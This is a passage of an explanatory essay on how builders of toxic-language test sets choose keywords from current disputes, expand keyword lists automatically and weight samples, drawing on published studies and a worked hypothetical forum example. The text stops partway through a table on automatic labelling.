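The full collection is less suitable as a test set because its labels are based on the kind of example given to GPT-3 rather than the text it generated. In a sample, people judged 67.7% of the statements from toxic examples to be toxic, and only 40.3% when the classifier had steered the wording. For testing, Hartvigsen and colleagues provide a separate set of 792 statements, each labeled by three people. For 90.5% of these statements, most annotators thought a person had written them.

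Text that looks human can still differ from real posts, as one of the team's training experiments shows. They measured how often a detector scored a toxic statement higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing. After training on ToxiGen, the HateBERT detector rose from 0.57 to 0.96 on ToxiGen's own test set. It also improved on three human-written datasets, but reached only 0.66 to 0.71. Much of the gain on the ToxiGen test probably came from learning how GPT-3 writes about these groups. A high score on a machine-written test can therefore be misleading if the detector was trained on text from the same source.

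Written tests also can't include expressions that their writers have never seen. HateCheck is fixed, so it doesn't reflect changes in language, and no general test would contain "pickers" as an insult. Röttger and colleagues suggest writing new cases in the language of particular communities. The Eastmere builders could find the nickname by searching the forum, then write a hateful sentence with it and a harmless one that differs by a word or two.

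## Whether keywords from current disputes find more toxic text, and what they miss

The Eastmere builders search for words from the hotel dispute because they expect many of the matching posts to be toxic. The Reddit rankings of Tufa and colleagues suggest that the subject of a discussion matters, but they don't show how many more toxic posts such a search would find. A small Dutch study, *Lower Bias, Higher Density Abusive Language Datasets* by van Rosendaal, Caselli and Nissim (2020), comes closer to measuring this because the researchers labelled tweets selected with and without a similar keyword filter.

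### Two ways to find Dutch disputes

The researchers began with all 14,122,350 public Dutch tweets from August 2018. They guessed that the month's most frequent hashtags would point to controversies, so they first collected the tweets containing them. Most were posted by bots and institutions such as news outlets, and the researchers immediately dropped the method. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) lists the hashtag filter among the Dutch team's suggestions, but the team had rejected it.

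For their second attempt, the researchers used Reddit, where users vote posts up or down. A community's "top" posts have the most upvotes, while its "controversial" posts have about as many upvotes as downvotes. The researchers took 48 top posts and 20 controversial ones from r/thenetherlands, which had 237,000 subscribers. They picked out the words most distinctive of the controversial posts, collected every tweet that contained at least one of them, and then searched again with the hashtags from those tweets. Together the two searches returned 784,000 tweets, or 5.6% of the total. The researchers read some of these and found mostly real people discussing controversial topics.

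The Reddit posts could be of any age, so the keywords came from the community's most divisive subjects over the years rather than the disputes of August 2018. Prominent words in the filtered tweets included "islam", "feministen" and the name of the far-right politician Geert Wilders. Keywords from a single month's news might do better or worse.

### How TF-IDF picks the words

The team chose the keywords with TF-IDF, short for "term frequency–inverse document frequency". It gives a word a high score if the word is frequent in one document and rare in the others. For a word *w* in a document *d*, a common version of the formula is:

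tf-idf(*w*, *d*) = tf(*w*, *d*) × ln(*N* / df(*w*))

Here tf(*w*, *d*) is the number of times word *w* occurs in document *d*, *N* is the number of documents, and df(*w*) is the number of documents that contain *w*.

Suppose the Eastmere builders have 100 forum threads. "Fairview" appears 12 times in the hotel thread, and only 5 threads contain the word, so its score is 12 × ln(100/5), or about 36. "Council" also appears 12 times in the hotel thread, but 50 threads contain it, so its score is 12 × ln(100/50), or about 8. "The" appears in every thread and scores zero however often it occurs, because ln(100/100) is zero.

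The Dutch team calculated TF-IDF scores over both groups of Reddit posts and kept the *k* highest-scoring words from the controversial group. They don't report *k* or which version of the formula they used, so another team couldn't reproduce the keyword list exactly. TF-IDF measures how distinctive a word is, not how hostile. With only 20 controversial posts, one long thread on an unusual subject could supply much of the list.

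### What the Dutch filter gained and lost

Two annotators labelled 500 random tweets from the filtered set and 500 from the whole month. They looked only for hate speech against minority groups, which is narrower than toxic language. After discussing their disagreements, they counted 18 hateful tweets in the filtered sample (3.6%) and 7 in the unfiltered one (1.4%). At these rates, finding 1,000 hateful tweets would mean reading about 28,000 tweets with the filter and 71,000 without it.

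The samples are small, however. The 95% confidence interval for the share of hateful tweets is 2.3% to 5.6% with the filter and 0.7% to 2.9% without it. The filter could have raised that share by as little as 10%, or made it six times as high.

The labels are also uncertain. Before the two annotators discussed their labels, one marked 12 filtered and 2 unfiltered tweets as hateful, and the other marked 32 and 8. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement) was only about 0.34 for the filtered sample and 0.19 for the unfiltered one. Still, both found at least four times as many hateful tweets in the filtered sample, so the direction of the result is the same with either annotator's labels.

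Many of the difficult tweets were suggestive rather than openly abusive. One presented the closing of a synagogue in Deventer as a sign of a western Europe with Muslims in and Jews out. The annotators found no curses or death threats in the samples, and van Rosendaal and colleagues think Twitter's filter may already have removed them.

The team didn't estimate how much hate speech their filter missed, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If 3.6% of the 784,000 tweets the filter kept were hateful, it caught about 28,000 hateful tweets. If 1.4% of all 14.1 million tweets were hateful, there were about 198,000 in total. The filter would then have caught about 14% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6% to 34%. The filter kept 5.6% of all tweets, and a random sample of that size would have caught about 5.6% of the hateful ones, so the low end of the range is hardly better than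 chance.

Even with low recall, 28,000 hateful tweets are far more than a test set needs. But they would be a poor sample if the other 170,000 differed in kind, for example by attacking other groups or using other words.

### The gain depends on the dispute

Razo and Kübler had much more data, from two large collections of comments that people had already labelled. One came from Wikipedia's discussion pages and the other from the comment platform Civil Comments. They drew samples of 20,000 comments from each, either at random or from comments containing words they expected to attract abuse, such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They also drew samples of comments that mentioned "Trump" from Civil Comments.

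| Source | Abusive, random sample | Abusive, many topic words | Abusive, "Trump" only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussions | 9.5% | 6.2% | not tested |
| Civil Comments | 8.1% | 9.3% | 13.6% |

On Wikipedia, comments containing the topic words were less likely to be abusive. This may be because the collection includes extra comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, and people who quarrel over an edit needn't mention religion or politics. On Civil Comments, selecting comments with the long list raised the share of abuse slightly, while selecting those with "Trump" raised it by two-thirds. "Trump" is the closest to a trend-based keyword, since the comments date from 2015 to 2017, a period that includes a presidential election. One name is weak evidence, but it suggests that keywords from a heated current dispute find more abuse than a general list of sensitive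 subjects.

The share of hateful tweets also varies greatly between disputes. *Revisiting Hate Speech Benchmarks* (2023) describes 51,367 tweets about seven political and social events, collected with neutral terms such as "Brexit" instead of hate words. Hateful tweets made up 0.2% of those about the Never Trump campaign in the United States (5 of 2,257) and 8.9% of those about the 2020 riots in Delhi (1,503 of 16,858). Offensive tweets made up about 12% of both. The choice of dispute may therefore matter less for collecting toxic language in general than for collecting hate speech, though two events from different countries can't establish a rule.

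The best kind of dispute to search for also depends on the place. In their one-day sample of Twitter, Tonneau and colleagues found no hate against political groups in the Arabic tweets, while hate against religious groups made up 41% of all hate in the Indian tweets. Keywords from party politics would suit Germany much better than they would suit Arabic or Indian tweets.

*Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) found almost no link between contentious subjects and abuse. Davidson and Bhattacharya used software to sort about 75,000 tweets from a dataset by Founta and colleagues into 30 topics. Only two topics were strongly associated with abuse, and both consisted largely of swearing. A topic about the Syrian civil war and other conflicts was about as common in normal tweets as in abusive ones. This is partly because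 Founta and colleagues had added tweets containing offensive words, so abuse about the war that lacked such words was less likely to be included.

### Abuse without slurs

The main alternative to dispute keywords is a list of slurs and swear words, but such lists miss a lot of toxic text. Yin and Zubiaga (2022), in *Hidden behind the obvious*, checked three datasets against 1,532 slurs and 298 swear words and counted the abusive tweets that contained none of them.

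| How the builders found the tweets | Abusive tweets | With no slur or swear word |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly indirect searches, with phrases such as "she is", "MAGA" and "gun control" | 2,927 | 2,163 (74%) |
| Mostly at random, plus tweets with offensive words | 4,965 | 2,292 (46%) |
| Hate speech lexicon | 1,430 | 22 (2%) |

A test set built with the lexicon would barely test whether a detector can recognise abuse in ordinary words. The search that included political phrases found plenty of such abuse, which is encouraging for trend-based keywords. But the datasets were also labelled differently. Experts labelled the abuse in the first dataset, and Yin and Zubiaga observe that crowd workers tend to rely more on individual words. In the other two datasets, only hate speech counted as abuse.

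An earlier comparison also suggests that searching by topic finds subtler abuse, but the difference it found may have come from the websites rather than the sampling. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, measured the share of abusive posts that contained a word from a lexicon of abusive terms. The share was 33–51% in three datasets whose builders had searched by topic, and 65–77% in three that were closer to random samples. When Razo and Kübler applied both kinds of sampling to the same sources, using a stricter lexicon, the share was about 65% either way on Wikipedia. On Civil Comments it was higher in the topic sample, at 39% against 32%.

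A keyword list that combines hate words with the names of targeted groups can still miss most hateful text. Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024), in *NaijaHate*, compiled 89 hate-related keywords and 45 words for groups that are often attacked in Nigeria, such as "Fulani" and "northerners". About a third of the tweets they selected with these lists were hateful, compared with 0.16% of nearly 30,000 random Nigerian tweets, a far bigger gain than the Dutch team got from dispute keywords. But 93.8% of the hateful tweets in the random sample, or about 45 of 48, contained none of the 134 keywords.

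The Nigerian team also selected training tweets by active learning, starting from a model trained on the keyword sample. A quarter of the resulting tweets were hateful, and 72.5% of those contained no keyword. A builder can therefore start with keywords and go on to find toxic text that lacks them, while keeping most of the increase in toxic text that keywords provide. The Eastmere builders could likewise train a first model on posts about the hotel, though a model trained only on that dispute might keep selecting posts about it.

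### A few subjects and a few authors

Keyword samples can also make a test easier than it looks. The best-studied example is a Twitter dataset that Waseem and Hovy published in 2016. Their search terms included slurs, words from disputes of the time such as "gamergate" and "notallmen", and the initials of a television cooking show. Many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football, so "football" and "commentator" appeared almost exclusively in abusive tweets.

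Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. This finding about training data also matters for testing because researchers usually drew their test tweets from the same dataset, where a detector that treats "football" as a sign of abuse is usually right. When Wiegand and colleagues removed just 25 such topic words from the data, the classifier's F1 fell from 80.5 to 74.7. It scored only between 53 and 62 on five other datasets.

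The Eastmere test would have the same flaw if the toxic posts came from the hotel search and the harmless ones from the rest of the forum, since a detector could score well by flagging every post that contains "Fairview". The builders can avoid this by taking both groups from the search results, most of which are harmless. As Wiegand and colleagues suggest, they could also look for words strongly tied to one label and add random posts that contain those words.

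A text's author can also reveal its label. Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found that one account had written 1,927 of the 1,942 racist tweets still available from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. Two other accounts wrote 2,284 of the 3,126 sexist ones. Keywords were only part of the cause, because Waseem and Hovy had also used their searches to identify prolific users. But a local dispute can easily have the same effect if one angry resident posts about the hotel every day.

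Most of the tweets labelled racist were hostile to Islam. A detector's "racism" score on this dataset would so depend mainly on how well it recognised one person's posts about Muslims, and would be little evidence of its ability to detect racism against Black people. The categories in a test set built from one month's news could also be narrower than their names suggest.

### Whose language the keywords match

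Some communities use the words on a keyword list more than others do, often without meaning any harm. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) describes how this affected a dataset collected with a crowdsourced hate speech lexicon. The lexicon had thousands of terms, but some that were common in African American English were also much more frequent on Twitter than the rest. The search therefore returned too many tweets in that dialect, and annotators often labelled them offensive because of words that its speakers use casually.

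Davidson and colleagues trained simple classifiers on this dataset and four others, then ran them on tweets by people whose language was typical of Black or white Americans. The classifier trained on the lexicon-based dataset labelled 17% of the first group's tweets offensive and 6.5% of the second group's. The gaps usually shrank but didn't disappear when the researchers compared only tweets that contained the same swear word or slur. They had no reliable labels for these tweets, so they couldn't rule out that one group's tweets contained more abuse.

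These findings are also about training data, but a biased test set could do harm in a less visible way. If annotators have wrongly labelled casual speech as offensive, a detector that makes the same mistake will score higher than a fairer one.

Place names and politicians' names aren't tied to a dialect the way slurs are, so trend-based keywords should cause less of this bias. These keywords may still favour people who discuss a dispute in the language of the newspapers. In Eastmere, the farm workers might call the hotel something else or write in another language. The search would then miss both their posts and any insulting replies.

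### What popularity adds

A slur list reflects the choices of the people who compiled it. A list of trending topics also depends on who can make a topic prominent. In the Dutch hashtag filter, bots and news outlets posted so often that their hashtags rose to the top without any public argument. An organised group could do the same on purpose. If thirty members of a campaign posted "#SaveFairview" all day, the hashtag would enter the keyword list and their slogans would fill the sample. Removing copies and limiting the number of posts per author would help, but less so if the group had many accounts and varied its wording.

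News articles may cover some victims more than others. Reporters can easily interview Councillor Dunmore about the threats, while the farm workers may be afraid to talk or may not speak the language. The articles would then supply the councillor's name as a keyword but none of the names people call the workers. The test set would contain more abuse of a politician than of migrants, whatever the true proportions on the forum.

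A platform's ranking rules also affect which disputes a test-set builder sees. Reddit's "controversial" list favours posts that divide voters, so it is good for finding subjects on which a community disagrees. It would leave out an openly racist post that nearly everyone votes down, or an insult that nearly everyone in a hostile community approves of, so a builder who relies on it may miss some of the worst abuse.

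The Dutch researchers' group later relied less on this method. For *DALC*, the University of Groningen's corpus of abusive Dutch tweets, the group took 50 keywords from controversial Reddit posts for each of several periods, including the weeks of the 2015 Paris attacks and the 2017 Dutch election. They then searched tweets from the same periods, so they followed trends more closely than the first study did. But they picked half of the tweets for each period with dictionaries of swear words and the other half at random. They also added tweets from two regions with high unemployment and from 15 users who swore a lot. Caselli told the University of Groningen (2023) that the team had combined several techniques to reduce the bias of using keywords alone. However, the additions have their own biases, and because the team also selected tweets by swear words, the corpus's abusive tweets cannot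 be attributed to the dispute keywords.

### What a score on such a test can mean

Keywords from disputes probably raise the share of toxic posts, at least when the dispute is heated. None of these studies gives reason to think that the posts it found are typical of a platform's toxic posts. Whether this matters depends on how people use the test set's scores.

A detector's score on tweets about current disputes can greatly overstate how well it would work across the whole platform. One dataset in the NaijaHate study consists of tweets from Nigeria's EndSARS protests against police brutality and its 2023 presidential election. Tonneau and colleagues trained a detector on part of this dataset, and its average precision was 70.5% on the rest but only 1.9% on random Nigerian tweets.

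Any detector would score lower on the random tweets, because so few of them are hateful. But a similar detector, trained on the team's own more varied tweets, scored 76.7% on held-out tweets from its own dataset and 22.1% on the same random sample. The two detectors did about equally well on their own test sets, so the event-based test gave no sign that the first would do so badly on the random tweets. Part of the difference between their scores on that sample may come from the labels, since the same annotators labelled both the sample and the second detector's training data.

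In Eastmere, the keyword search found 400 of the forum's 1,000 toxic posts. If a detector catches 80% of those, the builders can fairly report that it catches 80% of the toxic posts that match the hotel keywords, and use the test to choose a detector for that dispute. If the forum's owners apply that figure to the whole forum, they are assuming that the detector also catches 80% of the 600 toxic posts the search missed. If it catches only half of those, its recall for the forum would be 62%. To check, the builders would have to read about 16,000 of the unmatched posts to find 100 toxic ones.

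## How automated keyword expansion changes what is collected

The Eastmere search missed 600 of the forum's 1,000 toxic posts. A longer keyword list would catch more of them, but people are bad at writing such lists from memory. King, Lam and Roberts (2017), in *Computer-Assisted Keyword and Document Set Discovery from Unstructured Text*, asked 43 people, mostly politics students, for words that would pick out tweets about Obamacare, the American health insurance law. The median answer had eight words. Together they named 149 different words, and 66% of these appeared on only one person's list, although almost all were recognisably relevant.

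People are much better at recognising a good keyword than at recalling one. Ideally, then, software suggests the terms and people choose among them.

### How software finds new terms

One method looks for words that are unusually common in a community. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often a word *w* appears in a community *c* with how often it appears everywhere:

PMI(*w*, *c*) = log₂ [P(*w* | *c*) / P(*w*)]

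Here P(*w* | *c*) is the share of the community's posts that contain the word, and P(*w*) is the share of all posts that do. If "pickers" appears in 10% of the posts in Eastmere's hotel threads and 0.5% of all forum posts, its score is log₂ 20, or about 4.3.

PMI overrates rare words. Suppose the hotel threads hold 4,000 of the forum's 100,000 posts, and a misspelling appears in just two posts, both in those threads. Its score is log₂ 25, or about 4.6, which is higher than the score for "pickers". SAGE (sparse additive generative model) reduces this problem. It treats the community's use of each word as proportional to exp(*m* + *η*), where *m* is the logarithm of the word's usual frequency and *η* is the community's departure from it. A penalty keeps *η* at zero unless the data clearly support another value, and two uses of a misspelling are rarely enough. Both methods still pick up distinctive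 but harmless words, such as the names of moderators.

*Keyword expansion techniques for mining social movement data on social media* (Bozarth and Budak, 2022) reports that the most common method is to add words or hashtags that appear in the same posts as the original terms. One scoring rule is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of posts that contain both terms by the number that contain at least one. Suppose 500 local tweets contain "#SaveFairview". Of these, 250 also contain "#Eastmere", which appears in 5,000 tweets in total, and 150 contain "#NoHostel", which appears in 200. A simple count would rank "#Eastmere" higher, but its Jaccard index is 5% (250/5,250), compared with 27% (150/550) for "#NoHostel". Builders then add the terms with the highest scores. *Query Expansion for Survey Question Retrieval in the Social Sciences* (2015), for example, describes adding the top 20.

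Terms that appear in the same posts aren't always used for the same purpose. For example, the tweets that Bozarth and Budak collected about the LGBTQ movement included a shop's advertisement for 20% off rainbow-themed goods.

A third method uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) based on the words that usually surround it. Software measures the similarity of two words as the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

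cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

Automated keyword expansion can add the nearest neighbours of each seed term, either a fixed number of the most similar words or all words above a similarity cut-off. This can find a synonym that never appears in the same post as the seed term. But words that appear in similar contexts can differ greatly in meaning. In *LGDE* (Schindler, Jha and colleagues, 2025), the cut-off method started from five common slurs and insults in a hate speech dataset and added "competent", "honest" and "engineers".

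Builders can also ask a language model for terms. *GENDIS* (2026), a study of YouTube comments about gender in India, Kenya and Nigeria, gave a model a list of keywords for each country and asked for more terms in each language, without strictly limiting their range. Reviewers who knew the country checked the lists for ambiguous or rarely used words and suggested missing slang and coded terms. A plain prompt like this has no scoring rule. The model may list words that nobody on the forum uses, and the builders won't know which ones work until they search for them.

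### A wide list and a narrow one

Two studies of hate speech show how much the result depends on what people do with the suggestions. Neither was building a test set.

In *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online*, Olteanu, Castillo and colleagues (2018) studied how anti-Muslim hate, and speech opposing it, changed after terrorist and Islamophobic attacks in 2016 and 2017. They wanted to miss as little of this speech as possible. They first searched a 10% sample of all tweets for 91 terms, such as "ban islam" and "#nosharia". They then reviewed 2,088 frequent terms from the matching tweets and kept 612 that had any connection with hate speech, including comments about it. A second researcher reviewed the terms the first had rejected, so this check could only lengthen the list. Finally, they added 163 terms from tweets that annotators in an earlier project had labelled hateful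 or offensive.

| Source of the terms | Terms | New tweets | New tweets per term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original list | 91 | 958,000 | about 10,500 |
| Frequent terms in the matching tweets | 612 | 55 million | about 90,000 |
| Earlier project | 163 | 51.6 million | about 317,000 |

When Olteanu and colleagues expanded their keyword list automatically, the original terms supplied less than 1% of the final 107 million tweets. The added terms were far more common, and many weren't hostile. Crowd workers judged 48% of the final Twitter terms to be unfavourable to some group and 27% to be neutral or unclear. On Reddit, where the list grew to 1,257 terms, the figures were 32% and 43%. The researchers nevertheless describe the collection as more than 150 million hate speech messages. Irrelevant posts mattered less in their study because it tracked each term separately over time. Someone who built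 a test set by sampling the whole collection would mostly get posts matching the later, broader terms.

In *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) started with word lists from *Quantifying How Hateful Communities Radicalize Online Users* (2022), which used SAGE to compare four banned Reddit communities with Reddit as a whole. They then took the top 100 SAGE terms from each of another 21 hateful communities, up to 2,100 candidates. Three people rated each word from 0 (not hateful) to 2 (always hateful), and the researchers kept only words with a total of at least 4. They also removed words that had a different meaning on Twitter, which left 49 keywords.

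To limit the number of tweets, they searched five random five-minute periods on each day of 2022. They kept tweets to which Perspective API gave a toxicity score above 0.7 and removed sexually explicit ones, which left 4,437. The strict list and the filter suit a study that compares the amount of overt hate before and after a date. A test set collected this way would be too easy, because it would lack hate expressed in ordinary words and hateful tweets that Perspective API missed.

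### Training a model to write search queries

Xianyu is Alibaba's Chinese marketplace for second-hand goods. When users report a listing that its detectors have missed, auditors choose a suspicious phrase from the listing and use it to search for similar listings. *QExplorer* (Ren, Ke et al., 2025) trained a small language model to choose these phrases. The paper uses "toxic" more broadly than most research on toxic language does, and its examples include fake diplomas and paid companionship.

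In the first of two training stages, the model learned to imitate auditors from 25,772 pairs of a reported listing and the query an auditor had taken from it. The researchers left out single-character queries and long queries that had returned nothing. They kept queries that had returned only harmless listings, since there may have been no toxic listings to find that day.

In the second stage, the model learned which queries worked. For each past query, the researchers counted how many of the listings it returned had turned out to be toxic. They preferred queries for which this share was above 5%. To have several queries to compare, they joined the texts of up to 20 similar listings, which gave 619 pairs of better and worse answers. They then used direct preference optimisation, which minimises

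−log σ(*β* [log(P(*y*₁)/P₀(*y*₁)) − log(P(*y*₂)/P₀(*y*₂))])

where *y*₁ is the better answer, *y*₂ the worse one, P the probability under the model in training, P₀ the probability under a frozen copy from the first stage, σ the logistic function, and *β* a constant that limits how far the model moves from the copy. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

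The researchers tested the queries on 402 newly reported listings:

| Who wrote the queries | Queries | Found a toxic listing | Toxic listings in the top 100 results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditors | 321 | 157 (49%) | 725 |
| Model after the first stage | 325 | 165 (51%) | 1,212 |
| Model after both stages | 296 | 166 (56%) | 1,321 |

The gap between 49% and 56% could be due to chance, but the final model's queries returned 82% more toxic listings than the auditors' did. In 20 weeks of real use, its suggestions led auditors to 59.9% more toxic listings than their own queries had found. When the researchers replaced the 5% threshold with a preference for any query that had found at least one toxic listing, the second stage did not increase the number of toxic listings.

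For a test set, the most useful feature of this method is that its searches start from reports of missed content, which should lead to other posts that are hard to detect. However, the second stage made the queries less varied. This does little harm to moderation, but a test set needs many kinds of toxic text, and rewarding only the number of hits favours the kinds that are easiest to find.

### How expansion drifts

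Many builders expand a keyword list once, as the Dutch team did with hashtags. Repeating the expansion risks drift, because the posts collected with terms from one round supply the candidates for the next, so a single irrelevant term can lead to many others.

Suppose the Eastmere builders start with their four original terms and add frequent words from the matching posts without checking them. Some posts with "hotel" are holiday reviews, so the builders add "breakfast" and "rooms". Those words then bring in posts that are often about cafés and flats to let.

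| Round | Terms added | Posts retrieved | Toxic posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | four original terms | 2,500 | 300 | 12% |
| 1 | "pickers", "hotel" | 4,000 | 400 | 10% |
| 2 | "breakfast", "rooms" | 12,000 | 520 | 4.3% |
| 3 | "coffee", "rent", "weekend" | 40,000 | 720 | 1.8% |

After three rounds of keyword expansion, the builders have 16 times as many posts but only 2.4 times as many toxic ones. Of the 28,000 posts added in the last round, 0.7% are toxic, compared with 1% in the forum as a whole.

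Experiments with real data also show that repeated expansion can make results worse. In *Making FETCH! Happen* (2024), Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues looked for dog whistles, phrases that seem harmless to most people but have a hateful meaning for insiders. They took the ten nearest neighbours of each known phrase, then the neighbours of those, and so on for ten levels. The results were best at the first or second level. Schindler and colleagues tested a method that kept adding similar words until none qualified. They treated every post containing a listed word as hateful and compared the result with human labels. The original five words had a macro F1 of 0.86, and the expanded list had 0.79 to 0.80.

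Builders therefore need a rule for when to stop. Bozarth and Budak mention two possible criteria, the cost so far and the amount of new content that a round brings in. New content is a poor guide to toxic text, since in Eastmere the worst round brings in the most posts. A safer rule is to check each new term by hand:

1. Find the posts that contain the candidate term but no earlier keyword.
2. Label a random 100 of them, or all of them if there are fewer.
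3. Keep the term if at least 5% are toxic.
4. Stop when no candidate in a round passes.

A sample of 100 is large enough to separate useful terms from useless ones. A term whose new posts are 10% toxic will pass about 98% of the time, while one at the forum's 1% rate will pass about 0.3% of the time. In the example, "pickers" adds 300 posts, 60 of them toxic, so it passes easily. "Hotel" adds 1,200 posts, 40 of them toxic, and will usually fail. When it does, the builders never get to "breakfast" and end with 2,800 posts, 360 of them toxic, a precision of 13%.

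Hand-checking would also reveal accidental matches. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism in German Social Media* (2026) searched for "Jude", the German word for a Jew, and had to remove posts about the footballer Jude Bellingham and the actor Jude Law.

The amount of labelling grows quickly with the number of candidates. Labelling 100 posts for each of Olteanu and colleagues' 2,088 Twitter candidates would take more than 200,000 judgments. Builders can reduce this work by first discarding obviously wrong terms. *ArabDiscrim* (2026), a collection of Arabic Facebook posts about racism and discrimination, started with 480 candidate terms found through web searches and kept the 87 that appeared in at least three independent sources and that native speakers accepted. The 5% rule also has the drawback of excluding everyday words that are only occasionally part of an insult.

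### Common terms and copied posts

Even a carefully checked list can produce a lopsided collection, because a few common terms may match far more posts than all the others. If the Eastmere builders drew 600 posts at random from the 40,000 in round three, they would expect about 420 to match "coffee", "rent" or "weekend".

Copied posts make the imbalance worse. People repost messages, paste slogans and change a word or two. If 60 of a test set's 300 toxic posts are versions of one slogan, a detector that misses the slogan loses 20 percentage points of recall for one mistake. Builders can find near-duplicates by splitting each post into overlapping sequences of words and comparing the sequences with the Jaccard index. They can then keep one post from each group of close matches and record the size of the group.

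A large number of posts can also come from a small number of people. *The Surge of Anti-Semitism* uses about 58,000 posts from roughly 12,600 accounts on one platform and about 67,000 posts from only 1,000 accounts on the other.

Collecting more posts reduces random error but not bias. Suppose again that a detector catches 80% of the toxic posts that match the keywords but only 62% of all toxic posts on the forum. With 100 toxic posts from the keyword search, the builders would estimate that it catches about 80%, give or take 8 points. With 10,000 from a larger forum with the same bias, they would still estimate about 80%, give or take 0.8 points, so the estimate would look more certain while still being about 18 points too high.

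Keyword expansion can favour people who post often. In Bozarth and Budak's study, expansion methods found, on average, 75% of the people who posted often about a growing movement, but only half of those who had posted once or twice. A test set built this way may contain too little abuse from people who join an argument once and leave.

### Caps and weights

A cap limits how many posts each keyword can contribute. The builders might take 100 random posts for each term, or all of them if there are fewer. This keeps common terms from dominating the sample but changes each term's share of it, so an average over the capped sample no longer describes all the matching posts.

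Weighting corrects this. If a post had probability *π* of entering the sample, the tester gives it a weight of 1/*π*. The estimate of a detector's recall is then

recall = (sum of 1/*π* over toxic posts the detector caught) / (sum of 1/*π* over all toxic posts in the sample)

Suppose the Eastmere builders take 100 of the 2,500 posts that match an original term and 100 of the 300 that match only "pickers".

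| Group | Probability | Weight | Toxic posts in sample | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original terms | 1/25 | 25 | 12 | 9 |
| Only "pickers" | 1/3 | 3 | 20 | 8 |

Without weights, the detector's recall is 17/32, or 53%. With weights, it is (9 × 25 + 8 × 3) / (12 × 25 + 20 × 3), which is 249/360, or 69%. The second figure is the better estimate for all 2,800 matching posts. The separate figures, 75% and 40%, show that the detector has trouble with the nickname.

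The calculation is simple here because no post belongs to both groups. If the builders sample each keyword separately, a post with several keywords has several chances to enter. Its probability is

*π* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the sampling rates of the keywords it contains. A post with one keyword sampled at 5% and another at 25% has a probability of 1 − 0.95 × 0.75, or about 29%. The builders therefore have to record every keyword a post matched, and how many posts each keyword found.

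Large weights make an estimate unstable. Each toxic post in the first group represents 25, so missing one more would lower the estimated recall by about seven points. Weighting cannot account for posts that match no keyword, because they have no chance of being selected. The builders can include those posts only by adding a random sample of them.

### Coded and new terms

Supporters of expansion can reply that some loss of precision is worth it, because software finds coded and new expressions that nobody would think to list. Social media users change their words, sometimes on purpose. King and colleagues describe how Chinese users, once censors had blocked the name of the artist Ai Weiwei, instead wrote the character for "love", which sounds like "ai". During the Boston Marathon bombings, many local people switched from "#BostonBombings" to "#BostonStrong", so anyone who searched only for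 the first hashtag missed much of the conversation.

There is some evidence that software can find such terms. In *Multilingual Cross-domain Perspectives on Online Hate Speech*, De Smedt, Jaki and colleagues (2018) used embeddings to expand a list of 100 hateful German words to 2,000, including invented blends such as "refutschies" for refugees. They also continuously collected Dutch tweets containing known slurs, which led them to notice the spread of "kansparel" (roughly "pearl of opportunity"), a sarcastic word for an immigrant. Schindler and colleagues had more success with chains of similar words than with direct neighbours. Their method groups words that are closely linked to one another, and it found several slurs that an outsider might not know. It raised macro F1 only a little, from 0.86 for the original five words to as much as 0.875, while the simpler embedding methods lowered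 it slightly.

The dog whistle experiments are less encouraging. On a set of seven million tweets, the most any language model found was 60% of the known phrases, and only about one in 106 of that model's suggestions was on the researchers' list. Some of the others may have been dog whistles missing from the list. The test was also easier than searching ordinary Twitter, since one tweet in seven contained a known phrase. The models tended to miss newer terms, such as "jogger", which became a racist code word in 2020 after the killing of Ahmaud Arbery. Current models would probably do better than these small ones from 2023 and 2024, but they would still have difficulty with words coined after their training.

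Sasse and colleagues also tried filtering posts with a hate speech classifier before extracting terms. On data from Gab, a far-right platform, this raised precision but returned mostly open slurs, while plain nearest neighbours found subtler phrases. A toxicity filter like the one Hickey and colleagues used may therefore miss coded language that a test-set builder wants.

Automated expansion can also miss political nicknames. *A Comparison of Approaches for Imbalanced Classification Problems* (2022) gives the example of an expansion that starts from "Biden" and is not guaranteed to find "Sleepy Joe". Many embedding models represent only single words, so they can't suggest a two-word nickname.

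Expansion may work least well at the height of a dispute, which is when builders who follow trends collect data. Bozarth and Budak compared five methods on tweets about social movements, counting every relevant tweet that any of them found. In ordinary periods, the embedding method found 75% of these tweets on average. When protests peaked, no method averaged more than 62%. The true figures must be lower, because the total leaves out relevant tweets that all five missed. Pairs of methods found considerably more than single methods, even when the researchers chose the pairs at random. The Eastmere builders could combine embeddings with shared hashtags, then ask residents and farm workers which nicknames are still missing.

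## Whether automatic labels are accurate enough for a test set

The Eastmere builders' first keyword search returned 4,000 posts. Of these, 400 are toxic, but the builders don't yet know which ones. Software could label all 4,000 within minutes. Wrong labels do limited damage in training data, because a detector learns from thousands of examples and some of the errors cancel out. But in a test set, every wrong label counts as an error against a detector that classifies the post correctly.

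### How many flagged posts are really toxic

Suppose an automatic labeller flags 85% of toxic posts and clears 95% of harmless ones. In Eastmere, it flags 340 of the 400 toxic posts but also 180 of the 3,600 harmless ones. Only 340 of the 520 flagged posts are toxic, a precision of 65%. Like a detector's, the labeller's precision depends on prevalence:

precision = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)]

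where *p* is the prevalence, *s* the labeller's recall, and *c* the share of harmless posts that it clears. For this labeller, the formula gives:

| Collection | Prevalence | Flagged posts that are toxic |
|---|---|---|
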